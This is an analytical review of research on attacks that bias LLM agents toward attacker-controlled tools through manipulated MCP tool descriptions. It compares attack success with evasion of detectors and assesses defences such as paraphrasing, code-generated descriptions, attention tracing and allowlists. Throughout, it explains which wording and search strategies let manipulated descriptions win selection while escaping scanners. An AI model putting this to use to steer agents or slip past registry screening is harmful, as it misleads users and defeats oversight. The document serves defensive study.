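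Even if the result is accurate, it shows only how a length limit affects a model that had learned to write long descriptions. The limit applied when the trained model generated its text, so the model apparently had no chance to learn a shorter style. Dai and colleagues' own attack, GRAFT, has the same goal and produces descriptions averaging 70 tokens. It succeeded in 93.8% of cases on the same benchmark, more than CTH did without a limit. GRAFT's descriptions are still about nine times as long as the median honest one, so a fixed length limit would be less likely to catch them than a comparison with the other descriptions in the library.

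If the attacker only needs the tool to be selected, a longer description seems to help little. When Faghih and colleagues had a language model lengthen the descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool 32% more than the original and Qwen2.5-7B used it only 1% more. Shortening the descriptions made almost no difference on GPT-4.1 and reduced use on Qwen2.5-7B by 7%.

They also combined their most effective edits into one long description. On GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, it received more than 11 times as many correct calls as the original, while no single added sentence reached 8 times in the same test. Much of that advantage comes from how rarely the models called the original. GPT-4.1 used the combined description in 75.6% of tests, slightly less than the 78.3% for the assertive sentence alone. Averaged over ten models, the combined description reached 56.3% against a plain rival, compared with 81.8%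 for the assertive sentence. An attacker forced by a limit to cut the long description to that sentence would have done better.

### Paying with a longer search

An attacker may be able to gain stealth without losing success by searching longer. TSA offers a way to test this, because its search stops once candidates have won the selection for a set number of rounds in a row. Requiring more rounds gives TSA more successful descriptions, and it returns the one with the lowest perplexity.

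Dai and colleagues concluded that stealth needs extra rounds from a 54% detection rate measured with a short wait. Attack success already looked competitive at that setting, but it was highest when the search waited more than twice as long.

A possible explanation is that most of TSA's first candidates contain a directive. Later rounds rewrite the candidates for lower perplexity, so a search that stops at the first few successes may return a description that still has its directive, which is the kind of text this detector catches. Dai and colleagues don't say what the flagged descriptions looked like, so this is a guess.

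The 54% conflicts with the paper's main results, however. The paper twice names the short wait as the setting for its main experiments, where the same detector flagged none of TSA's descriptions. Chance can't explain the difference, because the reported rates fit a sample of 47 descriptions with 20 verdicts on each, and a true rate near 54% would not produce zero flags in a sample that size.

The listed setting may be a mistake, and the main experiments may have used the longer wait. That would fit the high success rate, the absence of flags and the researchers' conclusion. Alternatively, the ablation may have differed from the main experiments in some unreported way. Its tests certainly differed from one another, since the success rates of the simplest TSA variants fit a test of 60 requests and those of the full method fit 141. A mistake in the listed setting seems more likely, but the paper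 doesn't include enough detail to confirm this. If the main experiments did use the short wait, then stealth required no extra search and the 54% needs another explanation.

The extra search would take little time in any case. TSA took 273 seconds per task on average, compared with 249 seconds for ToolHijacker, and the attacker runs the search only once for each description. Dai and colleagues don't report the time for each stopping rule, but even a search that took twice as long would finish in about nine minutes.

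Without early stopping, success was reasonable but lower than with a well-chosen stopping rule. This could be a small sign of a real tradeoff between fluency and success, since a very long search may end with text that is extremely fluent but succeeds only narrowly. Rerunning the same search without the perplexity feedback would show how much success TSA gives up for fluency. The published ablations remove other parts of the method but keep this feedback.

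The more readable version of ToolHijacker also takes less computation. Shi and colleagues report that the sentence-level attack, which uses a language model to write fluent text, needs about 19 queries for each description, while the token-level attack takes about eight hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

The quality of the search can matter more than its length. In their work on tool arguments, Dai and colleagues softened the wording of an older attack that strings together several standard injection phrases, and its success rate fell from 88% to 15.5%. This drop may overstate the effect of stealth, because they only reworded the text and didn't test the new versions against an agent and revise them.

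An ablation of GRAFT separates the effect of requiring stealth from the effect of the search. On MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks through tool descriptions, plain rewording succeeded in 12% of cases and the full search in 88%. On a second benchmark, with only 18 cases, the rates were 16.7% and 100%. Both methods were supposed to produce natural-sounding descriptions, so rewording's lower success came mostly from weaker search.

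Success and stealth also improved together as the search got better. A version of GRAFT without one of its main components succeeded in 60% of cases, and a commercial scanner from the security company Snyk flagged 45% of its descriptions. A more exhaustive version succeeded in 81.3% of cases and had 24% of its descriptions flagged, but it needed four times as much computation as the finished method. On MCPTox, the finished method succeeded in 88% of cases, and Snyk's scanner flagged 13.3% of its descriptions.

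## Are the strongest attacks the most conspicuous?

Stronger attacks are not necessarily more conspicuous. Dai and colleagues ran five attacks on the same tools and gave the resulting descriptions to the same five detectors. TSA, the researchers' own attack, won the most selections and drew almost no flags. The detectors flagged the attention tag most often, though it was one of the two weakest attacks.

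### The five attacks side by side

The comparison draws its tools from MetaTool, which consists mostly of OpenAI plugins, and TSABench, which the researchers assembled from real MCP servers. For each request, an agent running Llama-3.3-70B chose from ten tools, including the honest tool the request called for and the attacker's version of it. Because ToolHijacker and TSA had also used Llama-3.3-70B as their surrogate, the researchers tested the same descriptions on four other models, including GPT-5.

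| | Attention tag | GAPMA | AMA | ToolHijacker | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, TSABench | 48% | 43% | 73% | 75% | 89% |
| Success, MetaTool | 45% | 45% | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Average success, four unseen models | 48% | 39% | 65% | 68% | 82% |
| Flagged by MCP-Scanner | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Flagged by MCP-Shield | 100% | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Flagged by MCP-Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
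| Flagged by the GAPMA detector | 4% | 0% | 0% | 9% | 4% |
| Flagged by the language-model detector | 90% | 0.1% | 0% | 85% | 0% |

The detection rates are for TSABench, where 2% is apparently one description out of 47. The success rates appear to be based on about 141 requests per collection, so each has a margin of error of roughly five to eight percentage points either way. The margin is larger if requests for the same tool tend to succeed or fail together.

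The tag and GAPMA did about as well as an exact copy of the honest description would have. Without any attack, Llama-3.3-70B picked the right tool for 82% of TSABench requests and 91% of MetaTool requests. If an exact copy took half of those choices, it would score 41% and 46%. GAPMA scored 43% and 45%. Because it was so weak in this test, its evasion of the detectors is little evidence of whether strong attacks can evade them.

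The tag's weakness depends on the model. On GPT-5, the tag reached 77% with MetaTool's tools but only 43% with TSABench's. Dai and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may respond more to a prominent marker, but the 43% result doesn't fit that explanation well.

AMA is more informative because its search rewards only selection. On TSABench, its tools were selected for only three fewer requests than ToolHijacker's, yet the five detectors together flagged its descriptions only once, and on MetaTool they never did. So a search with no stealth goal produced text that the detectors rarely flagged. This is probably because AMA asks a language model for a valid, attractive description of a tool, and the model responds with praise in ordinary words. Mo and colleagues, who designed AMA, found that agents favored general terms suggesting thoroughness and insight, which honest developers also use.

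The case is weaker on MetaTool, where AMA's 54% hardly differs from the rate of a plain copy. AMA also did poorly on requests that need several tools, scoring about 43% on each of two test sets, while ToolHijacker scored 69% and 74% and TSA scored 83% and 80%.

TSA had the highest success rate in all of these tests, and it kept its advantage against more competition. Its 89% success rate was measured against one honest tool that could do the job. Against three such tools, it still won 76% of requests, where chance would give it 25%. When the agent saw the honest description and all five manipulated ones together, it chose TSA's half the time, compared with one time in six by chance.

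TSA's lead over ToolHijacker is less secure. On MetaTool the gap is seven requests out of 141, which could easily be chance. With 20 tools shown, it shrinks to about three requests on MetaTool and eight on TSABench. The gap is wider on the unseen models, largely because of one model, QwenCoder-2.5-32B, where ToolHijacker scored 43% on TSABench and TSA scored 91%.

Even if TSA only matches ToolHijacker while avoiding the flags, that one counterexample is enough to disprove, for these detectors and tools, the claim that strong text must be conspicuous. But five attacks are far too few to show that success and detection are unrelated in general.

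### Success after screening

An attack that wins every selection is useless if the registry rejects the description first. Multiplying the success rate by the share of descriptions that get through gives a rough measure of what is left:

success after screening = a × (1 − f)

Here a is the attack success rate and f is the share of descriptions the detector flags. The table applies this to the language-model detector, using its detection rates for each collection. On MetaTool, the detector flagged 72% of the tagged descriptions and 79% of ToolHijacker's.

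| Attack | TSABench: before / after | MetaTool: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention tag | 48% / 5% | 45% / 13% |
| GAPMA | 43% / 43% | 45% / 45% |
| AMA | 73% / 73% | 54% / 54% |
| ToolHijacker | 75% / 11% | 83% / 18% |
| TSA | 89% / 89% | 88% / 88% |

The formula assumes that flagged and unflagged descriptions are equally good at winning selections, which may be wrong. If the most insistent directives both win more often and get caught more often, the descriptions that pass screening are weaker than average and the true success rate is lower than the formula gives. Whatever the relationship, success after screening must lie between a − f (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and 1 − f. For ToolHijacker, that range is 0% to 15% on TSABench and 4% to 21% on MetaTool. The detector flagged nothing for AMA and TSA, so the assumption doesn't affect their results.

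These figures also show how much attack strength an attacker must give up to evade this detector. Without TSA, an attacker who faced no screening would use ToolHijacker. Once the registry installed the detector, the attacker would switch to AMA, and the best available rate would fall from 75% to 73% on TSABench and from 83% to 54% on MetaTool. With TSA available, the detector does not lower the best available rate on either collection. The detector and the selecting model are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the attacker's better search.

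A registry that ran all five detectors would stop every tagged description but do little against TSA. Even if no two detectors flagged the same description, they would catch at most two of 47 on TSABench and five on MetaTool, leaving attack success rates of about 85% and 79%.

The 85% detection rate for ToolHijacker is an average over 20 runs per description. The detector might always catch 40 of the 47 descriptions and hardly ever the other seven, or it might catch each one in 17 of its 20 runs. In the second case, a developer whose description was rejected could soon get it listed by resubmitting it, unless the registry kept a record of earlier verdicts. Dai and colleagues do not report how much the verdicts on each description varied between runs.

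### The early case for a tradeoff

Wang and colleagues gave the clearest early statement that stronger attacks are less stealthy. They compared their direct attack, which puts a superlative at the front of the description, with the stealthier GAPMA. Each manipulated tool competed with five unmanipulated ones, so an agent choosing at random would pick it 17% of the time. Agents picked the tool with the direct attack 100% of the time in almost every setting, while GAPMA averaged 66% across its four styles and five models.

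To measure stealth, they asked five language models whether each of eight descriptions raised suspicion, which makes 40 verdicts per method.

| Description | Average success | Judged suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 17% (by chance) | 4 of 40 |
| Direct superlative | Close to 100% | 15 of 40 |
| GAPMA, authoritative | 82% | 0 of 40 |
| GAPMA, subliminal | 74% | 0 of 40 |
| GAPMA, exaggerated | 54% | 1 of 40 |
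| GAPMA, emotional | 54% | 2 of 40 |

The direct attack uses blunter text than GAPMA, and it succeeds more often but draws more suspicion. There is no such tradeoff among GAPMA's four styles, since the authoritative style, which presents the text as expert advice or a recommendation, was the most successful and drew no suspicion.

The size of the loss also depends almost entirely on one model. The authoritative style averaged 97% on DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, so an attacker lost almost nothing there by avoiding the superlative. On GPT-4o it scored 22.5%, barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o has some defence against manipulation, but they could not check this.

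The paper's own ablation is also evidence against a tradeoff between strength and stealth. Both the language models and the human judges found GAPMA's revised versions less suspicious than its first drafts, yet average attack success across all models and styles rose from 59% to 66%. The largest gain was on GPT-4o, from 9% to 22%. The revision step also told the model to keep the text promotional, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of a stealth constraint, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every gain in stealth must reduce how often the tool is selected.

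There are three reasons to be cautious about the suspicion scores. The judges flagged 4 of 40 honest descriptions but only 3 of 160 from GAPMA, which suggests that they were not reacting to manipulation as such. Before the test, the researchers had shown them examples in which the descriptions labelled suspicious were loud advertisements, and GAPMA's revisions tone down that kind of language. GPT-4o, one of the five judges, had also picked GAPMA's least suspicious candidates, so it had in effect already passed the descriptions it was judging.

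*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the direct attack on ten models, several of them newer. Every test combined it with a second attack that does concrete damage once the agent has called the tool, so the success rates, which average 30% to 43%, understate how often agents selected the tool. Comparing first stages is more useful when the second stage is the same. With a false error message as the second stage, the chain succeeded in 30% of cases when the first stage was the superlative and in 15% when it was only a name resembling the legitimate tool's.

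The success rates also allow a rough estimate of how often the agent selected the manipulated tool. Without any competing tool, the three damaging attacks succeeded in 39%, 46% and 77% of cases. With the superlative in front and honest tools present, they succeeded in 30%, 32% and 43%. If the second stage works equally well either way, the agent chose the manipulated tool between 56% and 78% of the time, well short of the near-certainty that Wang and colleagues found. The estimate is unreliable for single models, however. For GPT-4o-mini it gives 5% with one second stage and 77% with another, so something besides the wording must have influenced the outcome.

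Another result in the MPMA paper complicates the view that blunt text is reliably strong. Wang and colleagues gave agents eight servers that report the time, six manipulated in different ways and two honest. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini all chose an honest one, and said in their replies that they preferred the most straightforward tool. Only Qwen3 chose the server with the direct superlative. The test covered one kind of tool, but it suggests that conspicuous praise becomes less effective once every competitor uses it. TSA's text kept most of its appeal against similar competition, although that test used different models and tools.

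### AMA's own results

Mo and colleagues report higher success rates for AMA than the later comparison does. They tested it on four models in ten simulated workplaces, such as finance and healthcare. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its tools, the attack succeeded 81% to 96% of the time. When the attacker knew neither, the success rate ranged from 23% to 83% depending on the model. When the tool calls went through MCP, the rates were 81% to 88% with that knowledge and 20% to 75% without it.

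The gap between these figures and the later 54% to 73% may be partly due to how each study defines success. Mo and colleagues count the attack as successful if the agent calls the malicious tool while working through a multi-step task. Dai and colleagues mostly use a stricter test, in which the agent makes a single choice between that tool and an honest one that does the same job. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because AMA scored only 43% in Dai and colleagues' tests with several tools. They argue that AMA's text depends heavily on matching the field in which the attacker tuned it, which would fit the drop that its designers saw when the attacker lacked that knowledge.

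The AMA paper calls the attack stealthy, but it doesn't measure whether a scanner or a reviewer would notice the text. Its evidence is that the agent still finishes the user's task, which happened in 86% to almost 100% of cases when the attacker knew the field. This is a kind of stealth, because a user who gets the right answer has no reason to complain, but it applies only after the description has been accepted. The later detection rates are better evidence of whether the description itself looks normal.

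In the same paper, Mo and colleagues tested what an explicit order adds by running AMA alone, then with an appended instruction to use the tool.

| Model | Field known: AMA / with order | Field unknown: AMA / with order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 96% / 95% | 83% / 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% / 99% | 77% / 100% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95% / 100% | 39% / 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81% / 98% | 23% / 97% |

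An attacker who knows the field gains about six points on average by adding the order, most of it on GPT-4o-mini, while an attacker who doesn't know the field gains 43. Leaving out this conspicuous part therefore weakens the attack much less when the attacker knows the field. The experiments with fixed sentences showed a similar pattern.

The order appears to have been in the prompt rather than the tool description, since rewriting the user's query weakened the order when it was used alone. A directive inside a description might add less. But most attackers know what their tool is for and what people will ask of it, so the column for a known field is probably closer to what happens on a registry.

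### Did GAPMA get a fair test?

GAPMA performed poorly in the five-way comparison, which is surprising given its original results. A faulty copy of the attack could explain this, so Dai and colleagues regenerated GAPMA's descriptions for four of the eight original tools and tested each with ten requests on GPT-4o and on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used Claude 4 Sonnet because the original Claude model was no longer available to them.

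They report that their version did better than the original. For the time tool on GPT-4o, for example, the success rate went from 0% to 90%. But the figures they quote as the original results match, in all eight cells, those that Wang and colleagues gave for the exaggerated style, although they say they used the authoritative style in their own experiments. The next table adds the original results for the authoritative style.

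| | Time | Markdown | Search | Hot news | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original as quoted | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, original authoritative | 0% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, reproduction | 90% | 0% | 60% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Claude, original as quoted | 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 25% |
| Claude, original authoritative | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Claude, reproduction | 90% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 85% |

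When compared with the original's results for the matching style, the reproduction agrees well on Claude, at 85% and 90%, despite the change of model. On GPT-4o, the reproduction still succeeds far more often than the original, so the difference for the time tool, 0% in the original and 90% in the reproduction, is a real discrepancy and not the result of comparing against the wrong row.

Differences of this size are less surprising given how the tests were built. Wang and colleagues wrote most of their test requests by changing one detail in a fixed sentence, such as the name of a city, so the ten requests for a tool are nearly the same. In more than half of the 160 combinations of tool, style and model that they tested, GAPMA won either all ten requests or none. The result for each combination is therefore closer to a single trial than to ten independent ones, and a new set of descriptions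 can reverse it.

The check rules out a faulty reproduction, which would be unlikely to average 74% over these eight cells. But the same team found the same attack strong on four tools and no better than a plain copy on the 47 or so in TSABench. The two tests used different models as well as different tools. A newer OpenAI model did not restore the attack's strength, since GAPMA scored 36% and 51% on GPT-5. With only four tools, the reproduction may have drawn easy ones by chance. Whatever the cause, GAPMA's place in the ranking is the least certain of the five.

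### Reasons for caution

The researchers who designed TSA also ran the comparison, and all three earlier optimised attacks scored lower in their tests than in the papers that introduced them. For example, Shi and colleagues reported 96% for ToolHijacker on MetaTool, with the same surrogate, Llama-3.3-70B, and GPT-4o as the target. In the rerun, ToolHijacker reached 83% on the surrogate itself. The rerun's longer list of tools explains little of the gap, because the attack reached only 84% with five tools.

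This isn't necessarily improper. The new tests use more varied tools, and Dai and colleagues ran AMA's original code without changes. But they ran it only at its default settings, whereas they had tried several settings for TSA and knew which ones worked. A team with no stake in the result might find a smaller gap. Dai and colleagues also report that TSA succeeded every time in a simulated session with the Cline assistant, but they don't say how many requests that involved.

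None of the five detectors had been tuned to recognise text like TSA's, so its low detection rates apply to detectors a registry could install today, not to one developed using TSA's descriptions. The attack wasn't tuned to evade detectors either, since its search never used one.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the comparison gives no false alarm rate for any of the five detectors. Without one, we can't tell whether the 85% against ToolHijacker reflects an ability to distinguish manipulated descriptions from honest ones. The language-model detector's record on the rewritten descriptions is somewhat reassuring, but indirect evidence raises doubts about the GAPMA detector. In the original study, judges asked the same kind of question flagged 10% of honest descriptions, a larger share than the detector later flagged for any of the five attacks.

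A detector's false alarm rate can vary widely with the kind of text it checks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless messages returned by tools and found false alarm rates from 0% to more than 90%. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged about 1% of ordinary emails and web pages but 30% of the tool messages in one benchmark and 67% in another. Tool descriptions differ from all of these texts, so rates measured on them are no substitute for testing each detector on honest descriptions.

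A low false alarm rate can also come from a detector that seldom flags anything. *A2M* (2026) describes an attack that hijacks agents through both tool descriptions and the messages tools return, with an average success rate of 81% on five models. A language model acting as an auditor flagged none of the harmless tools, but it also flagged no more than a third of the attack's content, and only 5% in the scenario meant to waste the agent's resources. The attack has aims other than tool selection, but it is a second case, from a different study, of high success with little detection.

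The paper's introduction slightly overstates TSA's stealth. It gives a maximum detection rate of 4.25%, which is the TSABench result, but MCP-Guard flagged 6.36% on MetaTool, or three descriptions instead of two. The difference is trivial because, with 47 descriptions, even a detector that flags none could have a true detection rate of about 6%.

On MetaTool, three of the five detectors flagged at least one of TSA's descriptions, and none flagged any of AMA's. TSA is the strongest of the five attacks but not clearly the stealthiest, even though its search is designed to produce fluent text. If the conflicting 54% detection rate from TSA's ablation is more accurate, TSA's success after screening on TSABench would drop to about 41%, and AMA, at 73%, would be the greatest threat to a registry using this detector.

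## Which defences still work when the description reads as normal?

TSA's descriptions passed nearly every scanner that Dai and colleagues tried, and people ranked them almost level with honest text. A better detector of odd wording may not help much, because the descriptions may contain little of it. Other defences change how the model treats a description, who writes it, what evidence the defender looks at, or which tools the agent can choose.

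### When there is nothing odd to find

Every detector that reads only the description faces the same limit. If it catches a share r of manipulated descriptions and flags a share f of honest ones, then

r − f ≤ TV(P, H)

P and H are the distributions of manipulated and honest descriptions. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. At a distance of 0.1, a detector that flags 1% of honest descriptions can catch at most 11% of manipulated ones. In a registry with 10 manipulated descriptions among 10,000, it would catch at most about one and raise about 100 false alarms.

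None of these studies estimates that distance. They measure overlap in a single feature, so another feature may still separate the two kinds of text. Sneh and colleagues found that the perplexities of ToolTweak's descriptions and honest ones overlap almost completely, so no perplexity threshold would work. A minimum perplexity would penalise honest descriptions with ordinary wording. Adding length as a second feature helped, but the researchers point out that stronger classifiers would essentially detect AI-written text, which attackers can disguise. Such a classifier would also tend to flag documentation that honest developers had a language model write.

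The perplexity scores of ToolHijacker's descriptions overlap heavily but not completely with those of normal ones. Shi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.64 for the whole-text perplexity filter and 0.74 for the windowed one (0.5 is chance).

### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

StruQ and SecAlign are methods of training a language model to resist prompt injection. StruQ separates the input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data, and trains the model to follow instructions only from the prompt. SecAlign pairs each input that contains an injected instruction with a secure response and an insecure one, and trains the model to prefer the secure response. For example, if a document about rainfall contains an order to write a poem, the secure response answers the user's question about rainfall and the insecure one is a poem.

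Shi and colleagues ran ToolHijacker against the trained models that the two methods' developers had provided.

| Training and library | Sentence-level attack | Token-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, MetaTool | 99.6% | 97.9% |
| StruQ, ToolBench | 90.8% | 92.1% |
| SecAlign, MetaTool | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| SecAlign, ToolBench | 86.9% | 84.6% |

SecAlign reduced the attack's success more than StruQ did, but neither came close to stopping it. Part of the shortfall on ToolBench comes from retrieval, which this training doesn't affect. The token-level text reached the shortlist for 97.8% of ToolBench requests, so even in its best result the SecAlign model picked the attacker's tool about 87% of the time when it was on the shortlist.

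Shi and colleagues explain that their descriptions contain no jarring or obvious instructions and keep to the subject of the task. The second point is more convincing than the first, because the attack depends on a directive. But, as with known-answer detection, the directive doesn't displace the model's task, so a model that obeys it still answers the question it was asked, unlike the one that writes a poem.

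A description that persuades without giving an instruction is even further from what the training covers. The model has to use the descriptions to choose a tool, so it can't ignore them. If a description emphasises wide coverage and the model picks that tool for its coverage, the model has followed the trusted prompt correctly. To label that response insecure, a trainer would need to know that the coverage claim was false or that another tool was better, and neither fact is in the text.

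The attacker in this test did not tune the descriptions against StruQ or SecAlign, so an attacker who did might do even better. Shi and colleagues cite other research that found both defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed for them and make models worse at following instructions in general. The ToolHijacker results do not include the trained models' accuracy without an attack, so it is unclear whether these models are worse at choosing honest tools.

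### Paraphrasing the description

A platform can also replace the developer's wording. Sneh and colleagues had the agent's own model rewrite every tool description in an objective style before it chose a tool. Because the model rewrites all of them, the platform doesn't have to identify the manipulated ones.

The ToolTweak paper tested paraphrasing tool descriptions as a defence, both on the attack's best descriptions and on the blunt persuasive passage used for comparison. It also reran the attack's search against an agent that paraphrased, which shows what an attacker who knows of the defence can achieve. With five suitable tools, an agent with no preference would select each one 20% of the time.

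| Attack | DeepSeek | Gemini | GPT-OSS | Grok 3 Mini | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolTweak, no defence | 81.6% | 48.6% | 73.6% | 50.7% | 33.9% | 45.9% | 55.7% |
| ToolTweak, paraphrased | 48.6% | 30.1% | 63.3% | 32.7% | 27.2% | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| ToolTweak, retuned and paraphrased | 59.7% | 37.5% | 67.9% | 44.8% | 34.4% | 46.7% | 48.5% |
| Blunt passage, no defence | 68.6% | 56.1% | 76.4% | 89.4% | 38.1% | 61.2% | 65.0% |
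| Blunt passage, paraphrased | 30.2% | 21.3% | 37.5% | 22.7% | 20.4% | 32.7% | 27.5% |

Paraphrasing removed about 83% of the blunt passage's advantage over an unmodified tool, but only 45% of ToolTweak's. Once the attacker retuned the text, paraphrasing removed only 20%, and on Llama and Qwen it removed none. With paraphrasing, ToolTweak was the stronger attack on all six models. So a defence that strips out conspicuous praise gives attackers a reason to write subtler descriptions.

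ToolTweak probably holds up better because some of its bias is in factual claims, which an objective paraphrase would tend to keep. Paraphrasing also leaves tool names unchanged, and these can bias the choice of tool too. A platform could replace names with neutral labels, but the researchers didn't test this.

For honest tools, the researchers measured how close each model came to using all five suitable tools equally often. Paraphrasing brought the choices closer to equal for 88% of tools on DeepSeek and 60% on Qwen, but for only 42% on Llama. Equal use is a sensible goal when the tools are interchangeable, as they were in this test. When one tool is better, its developer needs the description to convey that, and paraphrasing doesn't separate true claims of quality from false ones.

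### Writing the description from the code

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTDESC*, discard the developer's description and generate a new one from the tool's source code. Their system, TrustDesc, works in three stages:

1. It finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, traces the code that function can reach, and uses a language model to remove parts that the tool never uses.
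2. A language model writes a summary, a list of functions and an account of the inputs. Before this, the system deletes the programmer's comments, cuts names in the code to 20 characters and removes promotional words from them.
3. An agent tries out the claims in the draft. A second model reads the records of these trials, and the system deletes claims that fail.

The first stage matters because tools on the same server often share code. One paper-search tool in the study uses shared code that can filter results by year, but the tool never passes a year to it. A description written from all the code might wrongly mention the filter. The third stage catches other errors. According to one draft description, a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried this, the tool returned an error, and the system corrected the description.

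Ye and colleagues tested generated descriptions on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. They wrote four tasks for each tool, two based on the original description and two on the generated one. An agent completed 84.1% of the 208 tasks with the original descriptions and 87.7% with the generated ones, averaged over the four models that wrote them. The gain is about seven or eight tasks, and basing half the tasks on the generated text could have favoured it slightly. But there is no sign that generated descriptions make honest tools work less well. Many of the original descriptions were poor, and 19 of the 52 gave little guidance on how to use the tool.

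The generated descriptions also preserved real differences in quality, which cannot be checked by paraphrasing. The researchers made worse copies of 12 tools and let each compete with its original. Agents chose the copy 41.6% of the time when it lacked security checks, 18.8% when it lacked one feature and about 14% when it lacked two.

Generating a description with the three commercial models tested cost $0.013 to $0.106 and took 26 to 97 seconds. A registry could therefore process 10,000 tools for roughly $130 to $1,060, though it would have to run each developer's code to check the claims. Using the new descriptions changed the cost and speed of the agent's later work by less than 2% on average.

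There is little direct evidence that TrustDesc stops attacks. Ye and colleagues collected seven published examples, five with explicit instructions and two that were only promotional, and found none of the offending wording in the generated descriptions. They compared the texts by hand and did not measure how often agents chose these tools. A stronger argument for the defence is that the agent never sees the attacker's description, so it never sees the tuned wording of ToolHijacker or TSA. An attacker would have to influence the generated text through the code, or the agent through the tool's name, which TrustDesc does not generate.

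Ye and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the defence and put flattering terms in function and variable names. Over 15 rounds, agents chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. They found no upward trend and concluded that the attack could not reliably influence the choice.

The missing trend is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an attacker doesn't need steady improvement and can keep the best round. That round's 67.4% would be a useful advantage, but it could be luck. The reported rates fit tests of about 46 or 47 tasks, and the best of 15 such rounds would reach 67.4% nearly one time in five even if the names had no effect. Repeating the best round on new tasks would show whether the advantage is real.

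Attackers could also get a fuller description by adding working features that few users need. The adaptive test covered only names.

TrustDesc needs the source code, so it can't handle closed-source tools or tools that run on the developer's own computers. The researchers drew 20 servers at random and dropped eight because they were remote or required paid accounts. The method also assumes that the code itself isn't malicious, and leaves checking for that to malware scanners.

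### Tracing what drove the decision

*MINDGUARD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each earlier token as it produces a new one. The method filters out tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning, then adds up the attention from a tool call to the user's request and to each tool's description. The result is a graph in which thicker links represent stronger influence on the call.

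In a normal call, most of the attention goes to the user's request and the description of the tool that the agent calls. MindGuard raises an alarm when a tool that the agent did not call has an unusually strong influence. The underlying rule is

I(T_i, c) ≤ θ for every malicious tool T_i

where I is the influence of a tool's description on the call c and θ is a threshold. Since the defender doesn't know which tools are malicious, the system looks for influence that is out of proportion to the rest of the graph.

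The system's reported average precision in detecting poisoned calls is 94% to 99%, and it identified the right source 95% to 100% of the time. Average precision summarises performance over many thresholds, so it doesn't show what share of legitimate calls the system would interrupt at any one threshold. The check takes less than a second and uses no extra tokens. It needs access to the model's attention, so it is available to a company that runs its own model but not to someone using a model through a commercial service.

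Wang and colleagues designed MindGuard for descriptions that misdirect calls to other tools. For example, a harmless-looking tool's description might make the agent open a private file with a trusted file reader, or change an email's recipient. They explicitly exclude direct calls to the attacker's own tool, reasoning that ordinary permission systems can handle those.

That exclusion covers biased selection. When an agent picks the attacker's weather service, the strongest influence comes from the tool it called, which is the pattern MindGuard treats as normal. An attacker wouldn't need to know about the defence to get past it. Permission systems may not help either, because a request for a forecast needs no special permission. Attention might still be useful if a defender could see whether the choice depended on a directive or on a relevant detail, but the defender would have to judge which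 parts of a description ought to matter.

Another option is to watch what the tool does after the agent calls it. King and colleagues recorded system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or connect to a network. On preference manipulation, their detectors averaged an AUROC of about 0.7 with either the system calls alone or the prompts, tool lists and transcripts alone, and 0.83 with both.

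That is a real improvement, but the sample is small and the detectors were trained on attacks of the same kind. Detection also happens only after the agent has chosen the tool. If the tool returns a correct forecast and its developer only wants the fee, its system calls should look like those of any other weather service.

### Limiting which tools can compete

The last kind of defence operates without examining the agent's choice of tool. An allowlist restricts the agent to approved tools. Pinning ties the approval to a fixed version of the description, so a later change has no effect until someone approves it. Provenance checks, such as digital signatures, establish who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it since. Permissions limit what a tool can do once the agent has chosen it.

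An allowlist blocks any tool that isn't on it, however well the tool's description is written, but the software has to apply the list before the model chooses a tool. Shi and colleagues note that existing policies of this type assume the tools for the task have already been selected, whereas their attack happens during selection.

The protection depends on which tools get onto the list. Suppose reviewers approve one manipulated tool in 20, and each approved tool then wins 89% of the relevant requests, as TSA did against one honest rival. The average success rate over all attackers would fall to about 4%, but it would still be 89% for users whose list includes a manipulated tool. Approving only one tool for each job would leave an attacker no rival to divert requests from.

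The other measures help less with biased wording. Pinning keeps a description from changing, even if it was biased from the start, and a signature identifies the author but does not show that the text is unbiased. Permissions can keep a weather tool from reading private files, but if an attacker uses the tool to collect personal data, as in AMA, the agent may send it that data as ordinary input.

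Much of the burden falls on honest developers. An allowlist of 50 tools drawn from ToolBench's 9,650 would exclude more than 99% of them, regardless of quality. Pinning also delays honest corrections until someone approves them.

Rostamzadeh and colleagues checked which of 49 attacks each of 13 defences covers. Two of their categories concern biased selection. The first is promotional or deceptive descriptions, for which they hold registries mainly responsible, and at most one of the 13 defences covers it. The second is "selection inducement", which they assign mainly to the software that connects the agent to its tools. They credit six defences with covering it, including MCP-Scan, which supports both pinning and allowlists.

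They assessed each defence by what it is designed to do, not how well it performs. MCP-Guard and MCP-Shield are also among the six, but in Dai and colleagues' tests both missed nearly everything except the attention tag. The taxonomy has no comparable measurement for allowlists, so the case for them rests on the fact that an agent can't choose a tool it isn't offered.

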